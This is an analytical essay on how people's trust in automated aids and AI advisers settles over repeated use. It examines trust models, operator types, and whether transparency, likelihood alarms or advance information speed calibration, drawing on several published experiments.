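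Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers begins high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The results support the claim that trust begins high. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. When people received feedback, they also quickly came to rely less on an AI that made mistakes. In the first experiment, the mixed AI persuaded 77% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation but only 54% in the fourth, and the unhelpful AI's rate fell from 56% to 35%.

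The claim that people don't gain trust is less certain, because reliance that starts at 83% has little room to rise. The third experiment left more room by using questions on which participants felt sure of the right answer. In that experiment, a helpful AI persuaded 67% of people who had seen its successes confirmed and 38% of those who hadn't. With around 50 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Confirmed successes therefore seem to increase reliance when people would otherwise resist the advice. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues also compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, and found that a helpful track record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. They caution that this increase was only marginally significant with a different baseline.

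Participants in the soil experiment also got no feedback, but their trust in the aid fell even as it improved, whereas reliance on the AI advisers stayed high. This may be because participants judged the advice differently. The soil aid gave no reasons, so participants who thought they had seen more blue could conclude that it was wrong when it recommended orange. The AI advisers could keep arguing until participants agreed, and those who changed their minds no longer saw a disagreement to count against the adviser. Without feedback, people can therefore trust a good aid too little or rely on a bad one too much.

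Arguments made the AI more persuasive, but people could learn from its record without them. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The experiments are a limited guide to everyday use. Participants had no financial reason to answer correctly, and all five conversations took place in one session. The AI was arguing for assigned answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually accidental. Feedback in the experiments was immediate and beyond dispute, but people who ask an AI about a diet or a career may wait months for an outcome, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

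### People whose trust never settles

Guo and Yang found large differences among the 39 people who rated their trust in the drones over 100 trials, although everyone did the same task. They describe three types:

- **Bayesian decision makers** revise their trust according to the drones' performance, and it stabilises with experience. Most participants followed this pattern.
- **Oscillators** report trust that keeps swinging widely.
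- **Disbelievers** report very low trust throughout, whatever the drones do.

Guo and Yang identified these types with a clustering algorithm, which grouped people who had similar scores on two measures: how badly the Beta model predicted a person's ratings, and the average logarithm of those ratings. The logarithm exaggerates differences near the bottom of the scale, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.10. This makes it good at picking out people who almost always report no trust, as four participants did.

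The oscillators are harder to interpret. Because one of the scores is the model's error, a person can count as an oscillator just because the Beta model fits them badly. Some may have been answering carelessly. Others may have been reacting sensibly to something the model leaves out. For example, the model treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally serious, but a participant might mind one far more than the other.

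The number of types also depends on the method. The driving study sorted its participants into two groups, "confident" and "skeptical". Confident participants started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the car braked late, and trusted the car more during the repair phase. Some skeptical participants' trust stayed low even after the car had performed well. Part of the difference came from earlier experience, and participants who reported good experience with vehicle automation began with an average trust of 88.6.

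Knowing a person's type in advance would be useful, since an oscillator or a disbeliever may need different training from someone who learns steadily. Researchers who later studied the same three types found that disbelievers were the least likely to follow an automated threat detector's recommendations blindly. They also built a decision tree, a series of questions about personal characteristics, that predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy. How good that is depends on how common each type is. If 70% of people were Bayesian decision makers, guessing that type for everyone would be just as accurate but would identify no oscillators or disbelievers.

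These differences make an average settling time easy to misread. Suppose 100 operators use the pump light. Seventy learn steadily and settle at 80 after 20 trials. Another 20 keep swinging around 60, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the remaining ten rate the light at 5 throughout. If the swings are independent, they nearly cancel out and move the group's average by only about one point. The average therefore appears to settle at around 69 after about 20 trials, although no operator has settled at that level and a fifth have not settled at all.

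A settling time for each operator is useful only if the researcher also reports the operators who never settle and the level that the others reach. The median in this example is 20 trials, which is correct for the steady learners but doesn't show how the other 30 people differed. The mean for only the operators who settled would be about 18 trials, because the ten who never trusted the light count as settled from the first trial.

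## How could transparency shorten the learning, and how could it lengthen it?

Transparency might help people calibrate their trust sooner in four ways. Information before the first trial could bring their starting trust closer to its final level. Information during a trial could let them learn more from the outcome. Knowing why an aid failed could stop them from giving the failure too much weight. And an explanation could let them check whether the aid was right when nobody tells them.

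The Beta model helps show how these effects would differ in an experiment. Suppose the pump operator's light is right 80% of the time, and each success has a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50, as in Guo and Yang's illustration. Trust then settles at 0.615. Suppose also that the operator has heard good things about the light, so trust starts at 0.90, and that this prior counts as 100 units of evidence (D₀).

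| What changes | Starting trust | Fall in trust if the first reading is wrong | Final trust | Trials until trust is within 0.05 of its final level | Trials until a tenth of the starting gap is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.615 | 19 | 35 |
| Better starting point | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.615 | 3 | 35 |
| Twice as much evidence from each trial | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.615 | 10 | 18 |
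| Failures weigh the same as successes | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 5 | 45 |
| No outcome feedback | 0.90 | None | 0.90 | Trust never moves | Trust never moves |
| No outcome feedback, but the operator can check half the readings | 0.90 | 0.30 if the operator can check it | 0.615 | 37 | 70 |

### A better starting point

After n trials, the share of the starting gap that remains is D₀/(D₀ + 26n). Setting the remaining gap to 0.05 and solving for n gives

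n = (D₀/26) × (starting gap/0.05 − 1)

An operator whose trust starts at 0.90 has a gap of 0.285 to close. The formula gives just over 18 trials, so trust comes within 0.05 of its final level on trial 19. An operator who starts at 0.70 has a gap of 0.085 and needs only three trials. A note that lowered starting trust from 0.90 to 0.70 would therefore save 16 trials without making the operator learn any faster. Both operators need 35 trials to close nine tenths of their gap, because that number doesn't depend on the gap's size.

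If this is how transparency works, an experiment should find a difference in trust before the first trial but no difference in the share of the gap that each trial closes. Trust would also drop less after the first failure, because it would have less far to fall. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that people understood the failure.

A firmly held mistake also takes longer to correct, because n is proportional to D₀ in the formula. An operator who starts at 0.90 needs 19 trials if D₀ is 100, 37 if it is 200 and 91 if it is 500. A manufacturer's confident but exaggerated claim could lengthen the learning by raising both the starting gap and D₀.

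Slow settling isn't always bad, though. Suppose a label correctly states that the light is right 80% of the time, and the operator's trust starts at 0.80. Because failures carry extra weight, experience will pull trust down towards 0.615. After 50 trials, trust will have fallen to 0.63 if D₀ is 100, but only to 0.70 if the operator believes the label more firmly and D₀ is 1,000. The operator with the firmer belief takes much longer to settle but is better calibrated throughout.

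### More evidence from each trial

Doubling the evidence from each trial halves the settling time by either criterion, apart from rounding. It also makes early reactions larger: the first wrong reading now lowers trust by 0.45. A researcher who looked only at that drop might conclude that transparency had made the operator less steady.

A trial can teach people more if they see what its outcome implies for other cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that people need to learn an aid's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For a light that fails in steam, the boundary lies between dry and steamy air. An operator who sees only red and green lights might need to see many failures to find the boundary, but an explanation that mentions moisture could reveal it after one failure.

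Bansal and colleagues had people inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Participants earned four cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for overriding Marvin. They couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. This person learned to override it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter. Telling the participant at the start that Marvin was wrong about small circles might have saved most of those rounds.

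Participants earned more when a single rule described Marvin's errors than when it took two. They also improved with practice when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and on no others. But when it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, only about half made the best choice, and that share hardly changed over time.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn such an untidy boundary, but the payoffs may be part of the reason. Accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earned one cent per object on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so people lost little by always overriding it. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, so typical people may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

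If explanations help by revealing the error boundary, they should speed up learning most when an aid's errors follow a pattern that people can't easily see. They should not help when errors are random, as with the quality monitors in the glass experiment. Bansal and colleagues suggested explaining the boundary itself but did not test this. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) takes up a similar idea for language models, where an earlier teaching method had failed. It proposes judging such teaching by whether users can predict the model's errors, rather than by the combined accuracy of user and model.

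### Failures that people understand

If an explanation persuades the operator to weigh failures the same as successes, trust settles at 0.80, which matches the light's reliability, but learning takes longer. The operator needs 45 trials instead of 35 to close nine tenths of the gap, because each failure now adds less evidence. An operator who starts at 0.90 comes within 0.05 of the final level sooner, but only because that level is now closer to 0.90. An operator who starts at 0.60 would already be near the old final level and would need 15 trials to approach the new one.

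An experiment should therefore find smaller drops after failures and a higher final level of trust. Whether the smaller drops are an improvement depends on what caused the failures. If steam caused a wrong reading, trust should fall for steamy air and hardly at all for dry air. If the explanation reveals a cracked sensor, trust should fall further than it would without the explanation. Researchers should test both kinds of failure, because a display that softens reactions to both makes people complacent.

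### Checking advice without outcome feedback

Without outcome feedback, the Beta model cannot update, and participants in Jones and colleagues' study relied on a consistently wrong AI as much as on a consistently right one. But people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) proposes that they do this by checking whether the adviser agrees with them when they feel confident in their own answers. Pescetelli and Yeung found that this works when the person and the adviser make independent errors, but distorts trust when their errors are correlated. For example, if steam both muffles the sound of the pump and disturbs the sensor, the operator and the light will tend to be wrong together, and the operator will take their agreement as confirmation.

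An explanation could offer a better check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through and highlights the path. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A list of the factors that most influenced the AI would not allow this, even if it described the AI's reasoning faithfully. The path still gives only a partial check, because if it crosses a wall, there may be another way through.

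Fok and Weld list results for 29 combinations of study and task. The person and the AI together outperformed either alone in all five cases where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they outperformed either alone even when no explanation was given. This pattern supports the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing the results, and they compared performance rather than how quickly trust settles.

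If explanations replace feedback, they should help much more when people can't see outcomes than when they can. The gap between trust in a good aid and trust in a bad one should also widen over the trials. If trust in both rises together, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than using it to check the advice.

### The case for rapid trust calibration

Some people never get dozens of trials with the same aid. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) considers military coalitions that form quickly, where an analyst may have to use AI services from another country's forces. The analyst hasn't trained with these services, and the data from a new operation may differ from the data developers used to build them. If every decision has high stakes, the analyst also can't safely learn the error boundary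 by trial and error.

Tomsett and colleagues want analysts to be able to adjust their trust quickly and case by case, which they call rapid trust calibration. They argue that this requires both the reasons for an output and the system's uncertainty about it. They especially emphasize epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, because a system should report a lot of it when a case looks unlike anything in its training data.

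In their example, an analyst uses a camera and an image classifier to identify enemy vehicles. The classifier names a vehicle's type, and the explanation shows that it focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy doesn't reserve its various patterns for particular vehicles, and so suspects a mistake. Later the camera picks up a vehicle with a pattern that was absent from the training data. The system reports high epistemic uncertainty, so the analyst knows not to trust the classification.

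Either an explanation or an uncertainty estimate could fail on its own. An explanation might be meaningless for the vehicle with the new pattern, because the image is so unlike the training data. An uncertainty estimate might not reveal the first mistake, because the classifier had been trained on that pattern and could give its wrong answer with high confidence.

Tomsett and colleagues propose this idea but do not test it on people. They call their example somewhat contrived, and it depends on the analyst having knowledge of camouflage that the classifier lacks. A less experienced analyst might find the highlighted pattern convincing. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that explanations of neural networks are often hard to validate and that people reason poorly about probabilities.

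To test the proposal, researchers could show newcomers the system's reasons, its uncertainty, both or neither, and see whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones in their first few decisions. How long trust takes to settle would be a poor measure, because an analyst could judge both vehicles correctly without any change in overall trust in the classifier.

### How transparency could slow the learning

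Reading a display takes time and attention. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that detailed displays can slow people down and distract them from critical information, although one study it cites found that workload need not rise. Suppose a display cuts the operator's settling time from 35 trials to 25 but lengthens each trial from 15 seconds to 24. The operator then learns in fewer trials but takes ten minutes instead of just under nine. An operator too busy reading to notice half the outcomes would also learn as slowly as one who can check only half the readings.

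People also have to learn what a display means. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people saw an AI's judgement about which colour of dot was more common, along with its confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. The two colours were equally common and the AI was right half the time, so only its confidence could help. In the standard condition, where high confidence went with right answers, people's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten.

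Even there, the AI's displayed confidence didn't match its accuracy. By the study's formulas, an AI that displayed 70% confidence was right more than 99% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly people would learn from an accurate display.

An AI's misleading confidence can delay learning for some people and prevent it for others. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 87% when the AI was consistently overconfident. When it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people got no more than 60% right over the last 20 trials.

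A few confidently wrong answers can also have lasting effects. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people an AI's confidence in each answer and had them bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was correct. One group saw confidence that tracked accuracy for all 60 questions. Another group saw five confidently wrong answers after the tenth question. This second group bet five cents on average, compared with seven in the first, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

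Misleading confidence seems to do some harm by itself, because a third group that saw five right answers with low confidence also bet less than the first group. The effect was smaller, though, so people who saw five confident errors may have been reacting partly to the run of errors. In a further experiment, people who saw five confident errors were almost as accurate at judging when the AI was right after question 40 as people who saw none (90% compared with 92%), but they still bet less, which suggests they had not fully regained their trust in it.

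Warning people that an AI's confidence is misleading doesn't necessarily help them calibrate their trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), helping people recognise miscalibrated confidence lowered their trust in the AI's predictions, even when the AI was underconfident and so right more often than its confidence suggested.

Finally, explanations can persuade people whether or not the aid is right. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's last answer was wrong. Across all groups, it persuaded 42% of people when it came with a conversation and 17% when it didn't. In the last conversation of the first experiment, where participants were unsure of their own answers, the AI persuaded them 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations make people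 accept right and wrong advice alike, reliance may level off early at a high rate, and a researcher who measured only settling time would see this as an improvement.

### The simulation with a 42.5% reduction in calibration error

In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 users who each made 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. They report that high transparency cut calibration error, the average difference between trust and reliability, by 42.5%, from 0.454 to 0.261. They also conclude that trust came to match reliability only under transparent conditions.

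The assistant was 60%, 70% or 90% reliable. Simulated users received no explanation, a confidence figure, a brief rationale, or full transparency, which combined the confidence figure and rationale with information about uncertainty. The researchers drew starting trust from between 0.3 and 0.7 and assumed average learning rates of 0.10 after successes and 0.30 after errors. The finding that trust fell faster than it rose therefore repeats an assumption.

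They don't give the rule by which transparency changed trust, but their results suggest that the rule itself produced the benefit. Suppose trust moves 10% of the way towards 1 after each success and 30% of the way towards 0 after each error, which is the usual meaning of such learning rates. Average trust would then get most of the way to its final level within about 20 decisions, whether or not the user saw an explanation.

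| Reliability | Final trust from the learning rates alone | Trust reported after 1,000 decisions with high transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Simulated users without transparency barely learned, with average trust staying between 0.43 and 0.52, while users with transparency ended close to the assistant's true reliability. The learning rates alone can't explain this difference. The program must have also treated the groups' learning differently in some other way, perhaps by weakening the effect of outcomes on users without transparency.

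People can learn from outcomes without transparency. Participants in the glass experiment saw no explanations, yet within 30 trials they trusted good monitors more than poor ones.

The reported errors are also hard to reconcile. If average trust without transparency stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, it would differ from reliability by only 0.21 to 0.30 on average. An error of 0.454 would require individual users' trust to vary widely around those averages, but Hani and colleagues say trust stayed near its starting level. They also describe the error over time as about 0.25 to 0.30 in one place and about 0.45 in another.

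The very small p-values don't make the finding more credible, because researchers can shrink them by running more simulated users. Transparency accounted for 73% of the variance in calibration error, but that figure reflects the program's settings rather than the behavior of real drivers.

A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, including which measurements would distinguish one explanation from another, but not whether people behave as assumed. Hani and colleagues call for experiments with people to validate their results.

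Akash and colleagues also used a model, but estimated its transparency effects from people's behaviour. Participants searched simulated buildings with advice from a robot that gave more or less information, and chose between light armour, which was faster, and heavy armour, which protected them from gunmen. The researchers used these choices and participants' response times to estimate how transparency and the robot's previous success changed the chances of moving between low and high trust, and between low and high workload. But the model assumes that response time reflects only workload, so if people hesitated because they distrusted the robot, it would count their hesitation as a sign of higher workload.

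## Do transparent displays and advance information speed up calibration for operators?

In experiments with operators and drivers, transparency often raises trust, and a few experiments suggest that it makes people react less strongly to a failure. There is much less evidence on whether transparency makes trust settle after fewer interactions, because researchers have mostly compared average trust, the change after a single event, or performance.

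### Alarms that show how likely a threat is

Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) explains that high-risk industries often set an alarm's threshold very low so that it catches every critical event. This causes many false alarms, and operators may start to reject the alarm altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A likelihood alarm is meant to prevent this by also showing the system's confidence level. It might show "warning" for a probable threat and "caution" for a possible one, where a plain alarm would show "danger" for both.

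In the 2017 drone experiment, Yang and colleagues gave some participants a plain alarm and others a more transparent likelihood alarm. They observed that the likelihood alarm may reduce the cry-wolf effect. This result concerns momentary changes in trust after failures. They also found that trust over the whole experience stabilises with repeated use, but this finding was not about the type of alarm. Neither finding shows that trust settled in fewer trials with likelihood alarms.

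Likelihood alarms might even slow learning. Suppose the pump has 50 faults in 1,000 readings, and the light is set to turn red at the slightest sign of trouble. A likelihood alarm splits the red light into warnings and cautions.

| Signal | Times shown in 1,000 readings | Real faults among them | Signals a perfect counter needs to know that share within ten points | Readings this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
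| Plain red light | 150 | 45 (30%) | 81 | 540 |
| Warning | 50 | 35 (70%) | 81 | 1,620 |
| Caution | 100 | 10 (10%) | 35 | 350 |

An operator with the plain light learns that most red lights are false and may start ignoring them, including those that the likelihood alarm would have marked as warnings. An operator with the likelihood alarm expects some cautions to be false, so a false one gives little reason to lose trust. But warnings are rare, so the operator needs three times as many readings to learn from experience how far to trust them as to learn how far to trust the plain light. The labels help from the first day by showing which signal to take more seriously, though not how much more.

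The drone experiment could probably show which effect is larger, because participants rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang fitted their Beta model only to the 39 participants who had plain alarms. Fitting it to the participants who had likelihood alarms would show whether those alarms changed the prior, the weight of a failure or the amount people learned from each trial. A lower weight for failures would be consistent with the cry-wolf result, but would also slow learning.

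### Telling drivers about a malfunction in advance

Researchers at Ulm University tested advance information in two driving-simulator experiments. Participants played a game on a tablet while their highly automated car overtook other vehicles on a motorway. After each overtaking manoeuvre, they rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a short questionnaire. The experiments therefore recorded how much participants trusted the car, how they reacted to a failure, and at least part of how their trust changed before it settled.

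The first experiment had 31 participants and did not vary transparency. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned before the fourth rating, signalled the fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after one more successful manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 for participants whose car had worked throughout, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

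Trust did not always recover so quickly. It dipped after the first request for drivers to take over at a planned system limit, then recovered. After another request near the end, it fell in both groups, and it was lower still at the last rating, one stretch of automated driving later. That was too soon to tell whether the loss would last.

In the second experiment, the researchers told about half of the 47 participants before the practice drive that large reflecting white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also described the stop in detail and let these participants experience one in practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. About half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the main drive.

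| Group | People | Before the main drive | Third rating | Fourth rating (just after any malfunction) | Fifth rating | Eighth and last rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little information, malfunction | 11 | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Advance information, malfunction | 12 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Little information, no malfunction | 13 | 5.66 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
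| Advance information, no malfunction | 11 | 5.13 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

After the malfunction, trust fell by 0.47 points among people with little information and by 0.08 among those with advance information. The researchers tested each group separately for a dip followed by a recovery, and the pattern was significant in the group with little information (p = 0.039) but not in the informed group (p = 0.199). They concluded that transparency can prevent the decline.

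That conclusion needs a direct comparison, because two groups can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing much. The published means and test statistics allow one. If the dip is how far the fourth rating lies below the average of the third and fifth, it was about 0.45 points with little information and 0.12 with advance information. The difference of 0.33 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.77 (p ≈ 0.14), so the experiment is compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit.

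Including the participants who had no malfunction makes the evidence look stronger. Ratings from informed people whose car worked perfectly also fell at the fourth rating, by 0.22 points, which is more than the drop among informed people who saw a malfunction. The researchers suspect that the longer set of questions at that point made people more critical. Subtracting the drops in the groups without a malfunction raises the estimated benefit to about 0.59 points, with a p-value of around 0.04. A result that depends this much on an unexplained drop among 11 people needs a larger study, which the researchers also recommend.

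If the benefit is real, the explanation may not have caused it, because informed participants had also experienced a malfunction during practice. In the first experiment, all participants had experienced one during practice without being told the reason, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when another occurred. Experiencing a malfunction during practice was therefore not enough on its own to prevent the drop. This weakly suggests that the explanation caused the benefit, either alone or together with the practice, but the two experiments used different participants and games.

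Before the main drive, trust averaged 5.19 among participants who had been warned of faults and 5.33 among the others, which is not a significant difference. The groups were small, so the true effect of the warning could be anything from a drop of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 0.4.

The ratings also give a rough estimate of how quickly trust settled, although the study was not designed to compare this. Trust is counted here as settled once a group's average stays within a quarter of a point of its last value. Among people who saw a malfunction, trust settled at the second rating with advance information and at the sixth without it. Among people who saw none, it settled at the fifth rating with advance information and at the third without it. If the information had made people learn faster, trust should have settled sooner in both cases. The informed group appeared to settle faster after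 a malfunction because its trust dropped too little to move the average more than a quarter of a point from its last value. The averages are too uncertain for any of these four times to count as a finding, and trust may not have settled by the last rating.

A smaller drop in trust also doesn't mean that trust was better calibrated. The questionnaire measured trust in the system as a whole, so it could not show whether informed participants became warier only near white lorries. Participants who saw the malfunction ended the drive with about as much trust as those who hadn't. That level of trust is reasonable if the emergency stop reassured them, but too high if the stop should have worried them.

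*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, a larger driving study, collected data that could settle whether transparency speeds up calibration. Its 239 participants rated their trust after each of ten intersections, and the researchers varied transparency between participants, along with visibility and reliability. In some groups the car never failed, so if transparency changed how soon their ratings levelled off, a milder reaction to failures could not be the reason. However, ten intersections may be too few for trust to level off.

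### Choosing which number to show

A correct figure for an aid's reliability can still mislead operators. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 100 out of 10,000 bags contain a threat, the scanner sounds for 95 of those and for 495 harmless bags, so only 16% of its alarms are real.

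Three descriptions of this scanner are all true. Its overall success rate is 95%. Its hit rate (the share of threats it catches) and correct rejection rate (the share of harmless bags it lets through) are also both 95%. Its predictive values (the chances that it is right when it sounds an alarm or stays silent) are 16% for an alarm and 99.9% for silence. An officer who reads "95%" and expects each alarm to be right that often starts with trust almost 80 percentage points too high.

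When an alarm sounds, the officer needs to know its predictive value, the chance that the alarm is correct. A label could give this figure before the first bag is scanned, but learning it from experience is slow. An officer who kept a perfect count would need about 52 alarms to estimate the 16% to within ten percentage points. Because the scanner sounds for fewer than six bags in 100, this would take roughly 880 bags.

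Du and colleagues tested the three kinds of information on 60 people in a task much like the earlier drone experiment. Trials lasted ten seconds, and each switch between steering the drones and checking their photographs took half a second, so checking the detector's work took time away from steering. People who knew the predictive values or the overall success rate relied on the detector more appropriately, and scored higher, than people who knew the hit and correct rejection rates.

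The likely reason is that hit and correct rejection rates must be combined with how common threats are to be useful, and people are bad at this. The overall rate requires no calculation, but it hides the difference in reliability between alarms and silences. It would be little help to the airport officer because threats are so rare there. These results on reliance and performance show that some information is easier to act on, but not that trust or reliance settled sooner.

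The same distinction helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Du and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in which participants used an identification aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid was always right when it labelled a soldier "friendly", but an "unknown" soldier might be friendly, hostile or neutral. Half the participants were told the aid's predictive value, which had a positive influence on their trust and reliance. In a follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, people relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined the identification with its likelihood than when the two were separate, and a random mesh pattern worked better than a pie chart.

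McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study used a decision aid based on a neural network, whereas most researchers in this area set the aid's accuracy by formula. Du and colleagues count the study among those in which likelihood information helped people calibrate their trust, adjust their reliance and perform better with the aid. This is evidence that the information improved calibration, but not necessarily that people calibrated faster.

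Other experiments found no benefit. Bagheri and Jamieson told people that an automatic monitor's hit rate was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Neither trust nor performance seemed better than in a previous study without this information, although comparing participants from separate studies is a weak test. Fletcher and colleagues drew rings on a sonar display to show how likely a target was. The rings did not seem to help people distinguish targets from noise, even though a likelihood for the specific signal being judged should be the most useful kind.

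An experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues shows that people can still learn from being told an aid's record after many trials with it. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides with help from an aid. The researchers then told half of them how many errors the aid had made, and those participants rated the aid more favourably. If people had already known its record after 200 trials, hearing it should have made little difference. The information immediately raised trust to a level that experience apparently had not.

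### Does transparency bring trust closer to reliability?

Across studies, transparency tends to raise trust. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis in which Sargent and colleagues expressed each result as a standardised effect size and examined routine work and automation failures separately.

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When automation failed |
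|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

These are large effects on the level of trust, but more trust isn't always better. It is slightly worrying that transparency increased trust and dependence most when the automation failed, which is also when it reduced errors least. Errors still fell, so people can't simply have been following bad advice more often.

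A better test is to give people aids of different reliability and measure whether transparency widens or narrows the gap in trust between a good aid and a poor one. Short describes four such experiments, by Gegoff et al., Kaltenbach and Dolgov, Hussein et al., and Wright et al.

| Experiment | Task | Reliability | Effect of more transparency on the gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues (2024) | Missions with uncrewed vehicles | 65% or 90% | Narrower |
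| Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) | Making coffee in a factory | 65% or 95% | Wider |
| Hussein and colleagues (2020) | Simulated task with uncrewed vehicles | 70% or 90% | No detectable change |
| Wright and colleagues (2020) | Monitoring a team of soldiers | 67% or 100% | No detectable change |

In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants made more accurate decisions with the more transparent display, and they were also less likely to reject advice they should have taken from the less reliable aid. The narrower gap in their experiment counts against transparency only if calibration means just that trust follows reliability.

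The two results are consistent if the display helped people catch the aid's mistakes. Suppose an operator chooses between two answers and can use a display to catch half of an aid's errors. Together, they would be right 82.5% of the time with an aid that is 65% accurate, and 95% of the time with one that is 90% accurate. The display halves the difference between the aids, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, so it makes sense for the difference in trust to shrink too. An aid whose errors are visible is more helpful than an equally accurate one whose errors are hidden, so researchers who compare trust only with the aid's own accuracy would wrongly conclude that this operator trusts it too much.

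Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people decided whether to close a school. They were supposed to close it if more than six inches of snow fell. An automated forecast was 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast erred because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data matched the forecast even when it was wrong. In the second, the algorithm made mistakes that the raw data could reveal.

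Participants reported high trust with or without the raw data. They trusted the 90% forecast more than the 70% one, but depended on it less than they should have. Transparency tended to help most when reliability was low and operators had the most errors to catch. Almost everyone has years of experience with weather forecasts, so participants may have arrived with firm expectations that one session could hardly change. The task may therefore underestimate how much transparency helps people using an unfamiliar aid.

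Trust doesn't keep rising as displays add information. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status. A second also saw the terrain features behind its decisions, and a third saw all of this plus the robot's predicted future state and the uncertainty of that prediction. Trust rose between the start and end of the session only in the second group.

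Boyce and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in workload or in how well they understood the situation, so overload doesn't obviously explain why the fullest display failed to raise trust. Seeing the robot's uncertainty may have given people a reason to be cautious, which could be good calibration. We can't tell from this experiment, because it varied the display but not the robot's reliability. Ratings from before and after the session also can't show when trust changed.

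### Adjusting transparency to the operator

All these displays give every operator the same kind of information throughout. Akash and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because extra information can raise trust but takes effort to process. They propose adjusting transparency during use, based on an estimate of the operator's workload and trust in the aid.

The model was estimated from a building-search task in which a robot surveyed each building before the participant went in. At low transparency, the robot reported whether there were gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. At medium transparency, it also showed a bar indicating the level of danger it had sensed. At high transparency, it gave still more information. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour. Meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

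We can use these times to calculate how much a participant could gain from reading a display. If the robot reports no gunmen, a participant with no other information should choose whichever armour is faster on average, while a perfect display would reveal every mistaken report.

| How often a report of no gunmen is right | Best average time without the display | Average time with a perfect display | Most time worth spending on the display |
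|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.4 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 90% | 5.0 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 80% | 7.0 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 50% | 7.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

When the robot's report is almost certainly right, spending even half a second reading a perfect display would waste time. A display helps most when the report has an 80% chance of being right, because light and heavy armour are then equally good choices. A display that takes two seconds to read would therefore save time in some buildings and waste it in others, so keeping it on constantly is unlikely to be the best policy.

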